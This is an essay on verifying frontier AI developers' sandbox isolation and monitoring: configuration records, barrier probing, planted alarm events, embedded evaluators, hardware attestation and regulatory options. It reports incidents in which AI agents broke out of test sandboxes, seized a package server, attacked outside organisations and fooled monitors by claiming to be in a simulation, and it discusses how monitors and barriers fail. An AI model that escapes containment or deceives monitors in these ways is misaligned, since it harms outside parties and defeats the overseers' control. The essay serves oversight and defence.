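Targeted search did much better and had found all three incidents by the second day. It works well when a failure leaves a recognisable trace, such as a reply from a public internet address in a run that should have been offline. Anthropic looked for public IP addresses and web addresses in the first stage of its later, wider search.

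Searching records works badly when the searcher doesn't know what the trace looks like, when an agent has hidden it, or when the relevant records aren't in the collection. Anthropic probably had the last problem. The transcripts that its first scan missed included the January break-in, which brings the known total to seven runs. If those transcripts were outside the collection of 141,006, as seems likely, no sample of that collection, however large, could have included the break-in.

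An auditor should first search the runs for known kinds of failure, then take a random sample of the runs that the search didn't flag. The sample probably won't include a one-in-20,000 event, but it can reveal a common problem that nobody thought to search for.

### A record of how each test was set up

An auditor who samples runs is much more likely to find a problem by looking for open networks instead of break-ins. A misconfigured test environment can expose every run inside it, including those in which the agent never notices the opening. If 1% of runs had an open network, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

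To check that the controls are in place, an auditor needs a reliable record of how the developer configured each test. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to preserve the environment and its logs after a run raises an alarm. A configuration record would exist for every run, so an auditor could also find faults that had not yet caused harm.

The harness could write the record automatically as each run starts. It would list the model version, the agent's tools, the network rules, the safeguards that the testers had switched off, the monitors that were running and the company responsible for the network. The most important entry would be the result of an attempt to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox. In Anthropic's tests the intended setting was "no internet access", so a record of only the intended settings would have wrongly shown that the sandbox was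 offline.

At 10 kilobytes each, records for all 141,006 runs would take up only about 1.4 gigabytes. A program could check every record, so sampling would be unnecessary for this fault.

Settings can change during a run, and the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the harness should repeat the connection test and log any changes. A developer might also edit an embarrassing record later. To guard against this, the developer could send a cryptographic fingerprint of each record to an outside body when the run starts. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the test, but any later edit to the record would produce a different fingerprint.

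Even an honest and complete record would probably not have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's July test, because the package server was an approved connection and a simple attempt to contact an outside address would have failed.

Outsiders could also use configuration records to see when an audit has gone out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding about a network filter could lapse as soon as a new set of filter rules appears in the records.

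### Attacking the barriers

To find out whether a barrier works, someone has to try to get through it. The tester uses a machine set up like the agents' machines and tries to contact a server that the tester controls. The tester should try this through every service the machine can reach, including package downloads, website lookups, logging and logins. OpenAI's agents have found ways out through all of these kinds of services.

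A message that arrives at the checker's server shows that there is a way out. If none arrives, the checker has shown only that this attacker failed to find one on this machine in the time available, so the result depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. An outside tester with only public tools is a weaker attacker than the agents the barrier is supposed to contain. The developer could lend the tester its strongest model, or at least let the tester choose the targets and read the full results of the developer's own attacks.

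A developer that knows the date of a test can make sure everything is in order that day. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections, but only at their highest level of assurance. A cheaper option would be a small program that runs on randomly chosen test machines at random times and tries to contact the checker's server. It would find simple mistakes like the one in Anthropic's tests, but not an unknown flaw in approved software.

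### Setting off the alarms

Outside checkers can test monitoring by staging a harmless action that ought to raise an alarm, such as having a scripted agent try to use a fake password, and seeing whether it does. The people on duty shouldn't know about the test in advance, but someone senior should, so that the company doesn't shut down a data centre or call the police because of it.

A planted event tests the whole chain from the action to the response. The checker knows exactly when the planted action took place, so it can measure the full delay, including the time before the monitor detected the action. OpenAI's 30-minute targets, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), do not include the time before detection.

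Planted events also reveal gaps in monitoring. Before July, a single planted event in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations could have shown that the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running there. The checker should spread the events across every kind of work the company claims to monitor, including routine work.

The number of planted events limits what the checker can conclude. If a monitor catches all 20 planted events, the checker can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of events like them. To conclude with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 95%, the checker would need to plant 59 events and see it catch them all.

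Planted events only show whether monitors catch similar events. Anthropic replayed the three incidents from its July disclosure to several of its monitoring systems. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The automated reviewer of its coding agent would have blocked two of the three incidents. A scripted agent that only tries a fake password gives no persuasive reason for its actions, so it wouldn't have exposed the weakness in the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. A good set of planted events should include some in which the agent gives a plausible excuse.

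A developer that has seen the test events beforehand can adjust its monitors to catch exactly those. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about evaluations in general, and want test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing what the auditors do.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. They can compare what the policy requires with what people do under pressure. An evaluator at OpenAI on 5 July might have learned that agents had taken over the package server, asked why the tests were resuming two days later, and seen the answer in writing.

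The best-documented example of inside access is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although it was a short visit after an incident and not a permanent arrangement. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their access had several limits, which METR set out in unusual detail:

| What the investigators asked for or needed | What they got |
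|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 at first, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion; about 1,300 in the end |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Data from OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access, but OpenAI supplied further datasets on request |
| The research model that did most of the damage | No access; OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model |
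| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited direct quotes from the chain of thought to 30 |

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They judged that, apart from the removals noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back, though it didn't have to, when they pointed out gaps in the data.

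But the agreement covered only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs would work. The investigators also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report, as METR's colleague at Redwood stressed too. Their work provides strong evidence about the agents' behaviour but very little about whether OpenAI's current controls would stop them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but they were advising the company under investigation.

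Depending on a developer's goodwill for access can also influence what an evaluator writes. METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

In late July, METR called on developers to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, The Decoder reported. The August visit didn't cover three questions that METR had wanted investigated: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

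METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The arrangement was useful before METR started, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised more lasting arrangements for outside evaluation. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, 卜's outlet reported that OpenAI would let outside organisations evaluate safety while its models were still in training and development.

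How much these pledges mean depends on their terms. An evaluator who works on site but sees only finished test reports learns little more than someone reading the same reports elsewhere. To check isolation and monitoring, the evaluator would need to read network settings and alerts without asking each time, attend the meetings where staff decide whether to resume a run, and plant test events. For their high level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine any system, process or decision and to have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security.

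Evaluators depend heavily on what the staff around them know. Nobody at Anthropic knew that its test machines were online, so an evaluator who interviewed everyone would have wrongly concluded that they were offline. A small team also can't follow tens of thousands of agents. The August investigators had AI agents help them with the reading, but considered these helpers' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

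### How hardware attestation works

Attestation lets a checker verify which software a machine is running without having to trust the machine's owner. It relies on a secure chip that holds a secret key nobody can extract.

When the machine starts, the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the machine's basic control programs and of the software image it loads. The chip then signs the fingerprint with its secret key. The signed statement can include a random number that the checker has just sent, so the owner can't reuse an old statement from when everything was in order. The checker uses the chip maker's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values.

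*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a developer and an auditor to work together without trusting each other. The prototype runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Once both sides have verified the enclave's signed measurement, the developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. The auditor never gets the model, and the developer can't train the model on the test questions because it never sees them. Customers can later use a similar statement to confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

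Schnabl and colleagues also measured the cost of processing 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

| Set-up | Cost | Speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The enclave takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, while the GPU takes about eight minutes. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

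The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in the available memory. This is very different from a frontier model spread across many GPUs, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, GPU enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar trial with Anthropic and UK AISI that used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but it covered only small systems outside normal production.

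A developer that wants to prove its model is isolated could avoid much of this expense by attesting the network filter instead of the model. The filter is a fairly small program on an ordinary processor, and the measurement could include its allowlist. An outside body could then confirm every few minutes that the approved filter was running with the approved list. These checks would be far more likely than a yearly visit to catch a wrong setting that lasts three weeks.

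### What attestation leaves out

A matching fingerprint covers only the software on one machine, so it doesn't show that the network is closed. An agent may have another way out, such as a second network connection, a wrongly configured switch or a neighbouring server. To rule these out, the checker needs a complete and correct map of the network, which no chip can provide.

The approved software may also be faulty. OpenAI's package server could have passed attestation on the morning of 8 July, because it would have been running the software OpenAI had approved, including the flaw nobody knew about. If an agent takes over a program that is already running, a measurement taken when the machine started will still match the approved software.

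The checker has to trust the chip maker as well. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the test.

Undeclared machines are an even harder problem. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 machines and runs 50 more that it doesn't mention. The checker receives 1,000 valid statements and no sign of the other 50, because a machine sends a statement only in response to a request. The omission may be accidental. A team may have set up a few machines for a quick experiment and forgotten to add them to the list.

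Finding undeclared machines requires evidence from outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines on-chip verification with methods elsewhere in the data centre and methods that rely on people. A network tap, for example, copies the traffic on a cable. If the tap sits where the building connects to the outside world, it covers every machine that uses that cable, declared or not. Analog sensors can help account for computing power, since undeclared chips still draw electricity when they are working hard. A checker can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it produces the recorded result.

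These methods cover only the buildings the checker knows about. A contractor built the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet, so equipment in Anthropic's own data centres might have recorded nothing unusual. To find a test on somebody else's machines, a checker has to rely on contracts, payment records and people willing to speak up. Brundage and colleagues would therefore pay rewards to whistleblowers who report computing power the company hasn't accounted for, even at the level where auditors have signed evidence from the hardware.

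## Whether regulators can rely on those checks

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit helps a regulator only if the auditor can see the controls, understands them and has no reason to soften the findings. Critics doubt all three, and object that results go out of date quickly and that much of the detail may have to stay secret.

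### What the developer lets the checker see

Most outside testing depends on developers' goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers told Axios they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

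SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A tester can also lose access altogether. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told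 MPs that no organisation outside the US had the model and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

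On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, so it is unclear whether they included the models the dispute is about. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

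This dispute matters less for isolation than it may seem, because a tester who receives a model can learn what it might do after an escape but nothing about the developer's own sandbox. Even when UK AISI had good access to models, developers did not tell it how those models were trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). To check isolation, UK AISI would need network settings, logs and interviews with staff.

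Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would answer much of the objection. A developer could still hide a document from an official with a legal right to see it, but it would risk a penalty as well as embarrassment. The European Commission already has a legal right to see developers' documents. Voluntary access is a poor basis for regulation because the developer can end it when the results become awkward.

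### Checkers with failures of their own

UK AISI's agents attacked outsiders in July, and the specialist firm Irregular supplied the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached real companies. Regulators could reasonably question whether to trust such organisations to judge anyone else's sandbox.

Checkers also have trouble matching AI companies' pay and affording materials for harder tests. The Star reports that UK AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, except to its senior leaders, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Even a well-funded checker may measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI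 Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

UK AISI's defenders point to its record. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings through its open-source harness. It also published a detailed account of its own failure and, on 23 October, an analysis of why Mythos 5 carried out the attack.

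Inspecting someone else's controls is a different job from running a dangerous agent. An inspector who reads a firewall's rules or tries to send a harmless message out of a sandbox puts nobody at risk. The summer's failures are a good reason to make testers follow the same isolation rules as developers and to have another organisation inspect them, but they don't show that inspection is useless. Competence is a more serious concern when the checker has to attack a barrier, because an unskilled attacker will fail to break a weak barrier and then approve it.

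### Who pays the checker

In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. An evaluator who reported a badly isolated test could put that deal at risk. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

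Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR depends on good relations with developers for access. It has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

Public bodies have this problem too. In September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected that the head of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what conflict-of-interest assessment the government had made.

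Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so excluding everyone with a past connection could leave a regulator with nobody qualified. Evaluators can at least disclose their ties. SecureBio has published principles that expand on AEF-1 and applies them to every assessment it conducts.

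Auditors with ties to a developer can still disagree with it publicly, as METR did with OpenAI over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. A conflict of interest is most dangerous when a finding depends on judgement, such as whether a developer should have stopped a run. It does less damage to a mechanical test, such as whether a message from a supposedly sealed machine reaches an outside server. A friendly auditor could still choose the best-maintained machines for the test, so the regulator should choose them. The regulator could also pay auditors from a fund to which all developers contribute, so that no auditor depends on pleasing one client.

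### How quickly a check goes out of date

Before the summer's incidents, UK AISI described independent evaluations as a "snapshot" and considered the science too immature to certify a system as safe. Network settings are easier to examine than a model's behaviour, but they change more often, and an engineer can open a connection an hour after the auditor leaves.

How much this matters depends on how long a fault lasts and how often someone checks. The table assumes that checks are evenly spaced, that the fault begins at a random time, and that any check made during the fault detects it.

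| Time between checks | Chance of catching a fault that lasts three weeks | Chance of catching a fault that lasts one day |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 6% | 0.3% |
| Three months | 23% | 1% |
| A month | 69% | 3% |
| A week | 100% | 14% |
| An hour | 100% | 100% |

Yearly audits are therefore almost useless for catching short-lived mistakes. People can't inspect every machine each hour, but a program can test each one by trying to send a message from it. For simple faults in settings, the objection is to how the checks are done, and automating them largely answers it.

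Automation doesn't help when the model improves but the barrier stays the same. UK AISI's network was no more open in July than before, but the agents using it had become more capable. An audit finding should therefore expire when the developer puts a stronger model behind the barrier, even if the settings haven't changed.

The timing of checks matters as well as their frequency. Many outside tests take place just before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote that this is no longer the important time to test, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a check before release would have come too late for GPT-5.6 Sol and would never have happened for the research model, which OpenAI didn't plan to release.

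### Secrecy

An attacker could use a map of a developer's network or a list of what its monitors look for, and so could an AI agent that found a copy. Developers therefore have reason to keep inspectors' findings private, both for security and to protect trade secrets.

Governments keep secrets about testing for similar reasons. A British minister told Parliament in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models UK AISI tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified process to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

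If nobody outside government can see what officials examined, the public has to trust the government instead of the developer. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that the US government's approach has failed to build trust. Cybersecurity Dive reported that when the federal testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, a former White House cyber official urged it to publish what it tests for as well as which companies it tests with. Legislators can have trouble getting answers too. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that UK AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting his parliamentary committee had requested.

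Secrecy rules can also hinder outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who depend on staff to explain a company's systems would learn less if those staff were afraid to talk, so employees need legal protection when they answer an official evaluator's questions.

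None of this justifies hiding the details from a regulator that can protect them. The public could receive a shorter account. Suppose an inspector tried six ways to send a message out of each of 200 machines, and two messages got through. Publishing those numbers, the date and whether the developer has closed the openings would reveal very little to an attacker. Once the openings were closed, the inspector could usually describe the flaws as well, so that other developers could look for them.

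### Five answers to who should check

| Who checks | Prominent supporters | What gives the checker access | Main weakness for isolation and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | President Trump | It already has access | It can choose not to look |
| A body funded by the industry | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Voluntary agreements at first | It would test models, not sandboxes |
| Registered private auditors | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act; Anthropic | A contract, backed by law | Developers choose and pay them |
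| Resident government examiners | Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act draft | A legal right | Few qualified staff; political pressure |
| The company first, with government verification | The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* | Disclosure laws | Officials have few ways to verify |

Trump has praised the industry's "self-policing". Companies do know their own systems best, and OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that an outside tester would probably have missed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording is the closest the accord has come to requiring isolation. The companies also committed to set minimum internal standards by 31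 January 2027.

A company can write a standard it already meets, and Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in recorded in its own transcripts. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports required audits, says models are becoming harder to oversee and it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Internal checks are necessary, but a regulator that relied on them alone would learn only what the company had looked for and decided to report.

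In July Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US securities brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Passing could later become a condition of selling a model in the US. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

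The comparison with FINRA leaves out that FINRA gets its force from a US law requiring most brokers to join and from its power to fine or expel them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that comparable international bodies worked because those who refused to comply faced real penalties. FINRA has also missed serious fraud. In 2009, a review commissioned by its board found that FINRA and its predecessor had mishandled several warnings about the Stanford investment fraud. The body Hassabis proposes would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, so it wouldn't necessarily examine the sandboxes where developers train them.

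Private auditors could carry out more checks, because several firms can hire and work at once. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) described a newly passed California law that creates a framework for independent organisations to test frontier models before release. He objected that such laws become outdated almost immediately. This is a strong argument against writing test methods into a statute, but a weaker one against licensing organisations that can change their methods. The bigger problem is still that developers may choose their own auditors.

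Resident examiners would be harder for a company to dismiss. They could see alerts as they arrived and would know which problems staff had left unresolved. But they would work for a government that might use its access for other purposes. After the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the controls had become "a standing policy tool" against companies that become "inconvenient". Examiners should have to publish their reasons for stopping a run, with secret details removed, and a court should be able to review the decision quickly.

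### The case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI, and its principles influenced the state's law on frontier developers. That law lets companies design their own controls. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues present it as a way to gather evidence that legislators can use to write better rules.

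In an earlier Carnegie article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a related case for revising safeguards often. He compares companies' safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He thinks critics should focus less on how rigorous each version is and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions.

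The approach produces useful evidence only if someone does the verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI quotes the California report, which found transparency alone insufficient because companies can distort public understanding, as tobacco companies did. Ziosi and colleagues largely accept the need for better verification, so the dispute is mainly about whether to require it before the methods mature.

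On 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to require independent audits of AI models and their development now (ARI, 2026). They also asked for binding government safety standards and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They want models examined before companies use them internally as well as before public release, which would cover more of the summer's failures than a check only before public release.

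The letter doesn't specify what auditors should examine, who would choose them or how to pay them. These details would determine whether an audit found an open network. Still, the signatories are right that a regulator can order simple checks before there is a complete science of AI safety. For example, an auditor can test whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet, even if nobody has settled how to measure a model's intentions.

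### What bank and nuclear inspectors can measure

Supporters of resident examiners can point to banking and nuclear power, where governments have long inspected private companies from the inside. Inspectors in both industries have agreed quantities with known limits to check, which AI doesn't yet have.

Regulators have no ratio that shows whether a sandbox is strong enough for the model inside it. A bank examiner, by contrast, can calculate how much capital a bank holds against its loans and compare it with the legal minimum. The examiner can also confirm many balances with another party, such as a borrower or the central bank. Router logs can provide a similar check on an agent's transcript, because they may include connections that the transcript omits.

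Even good measurements don't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or acted forcefully enough on those they found. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in July when they resumed tests two days after discovering the break-in at the package server. An examiner inside an AI company would need the power to set repair deadlines and to stop the affected runs if the company missed them.

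At US nuclear power plants, resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can compare pressures, temperatures and the thickness of metal parts with design limits. Engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Frontier AI developers have no comparable failure rates for their isolation measures, because each new model may find ways out that earlier models missed. Unlike a valve, an agent may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

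Resident inspectors didn't prevent the near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had earlier let the owner postpone an inspection, and its inspector general found that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the decision. An AI regulator would face the same temptation when a company warned that a halt would set its research back by months.

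The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for secret nuclear weapons programmes by measuring uranium and plutonium, comparing the amounts with a country's records, and using seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Comparing amounts wouldn't reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Computer chips are more like nuclear material because inspectors can count them, but inspectors can't tell from the count whether the agents running on the chips can reach the internet.

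Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of which was at the same complex as buildings they inspected. The agency later gained wider access to undeclared sites in countries that agreed to it. AI inspections would have the same weakness if they covered only the machines on a developer's list, especially since contractors run some tests elsewhere.

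### What a regulator could verify today

An inspector with access to the systems could use existing methods to test some claims about isolation and monitoring, but each test would still require the inspector to take something on trust.

| Developer's claim | What an inspector could do today | What the regulator would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| One company is responsible for keeping each test offline | Read the policy and the contracts | That staff follow them |
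| This machine can't reach the internet | Try to send messages out through every service it uses | That no unknown flaw offers another way out |
| The agent's token works only where the task needs it | Try the token on other systems | That the agent can't obtain another one |
| Agents can't change the logs or turn off the monitors | Try both with the agent's permissions | That an agent couldn't gain wider permissions |
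| Monitors raise an alarm within a stated time | Plant harmless events and time the response | That monitors would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour |
| Staff stop a run after a serious alarm | Hold an unannounced drill | That they would also stop a valuable run near a deadline |

These checks cover only the present. To confirm that every declared run over the past year was offline, an inspector would need the developer's records of each connection test, protected from later changes. Without such records, the regulator has to rely on the developer's statements.

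A regulator would also have to trust the developer's claim that it had declared every machine and every contractor. Methods for finding undeclared computing are still too limited to verify this. Claims about a model's motives are even harder to check. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. A harmless-looking chain of thought during an inspection is therefore poor evidence that the model would behave well if a filter failed.

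Even a regulator able to run these checks may lack the legal right to do so. The European Commission can demand documents but has no express power to enter a data centre and test the connections. US and British officials mostly depend on agreements with the developers. As of early December 2026, a regulator in any of these places would generally need the company's permission to carry out the more informative tests in the table.

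A regulator can still reduce its dependence on claims it can't verify, such as the claim that a network filter has no unknown flaws. It can check that a second barrier exists, that the two barriers run different software, and that an agent with full control of the first can't get past the second. In July, such a test would have started with an agent that already controlled OpenAI's package server, so the inspector wouldn't have needed to know about the flaw that let the agents in.
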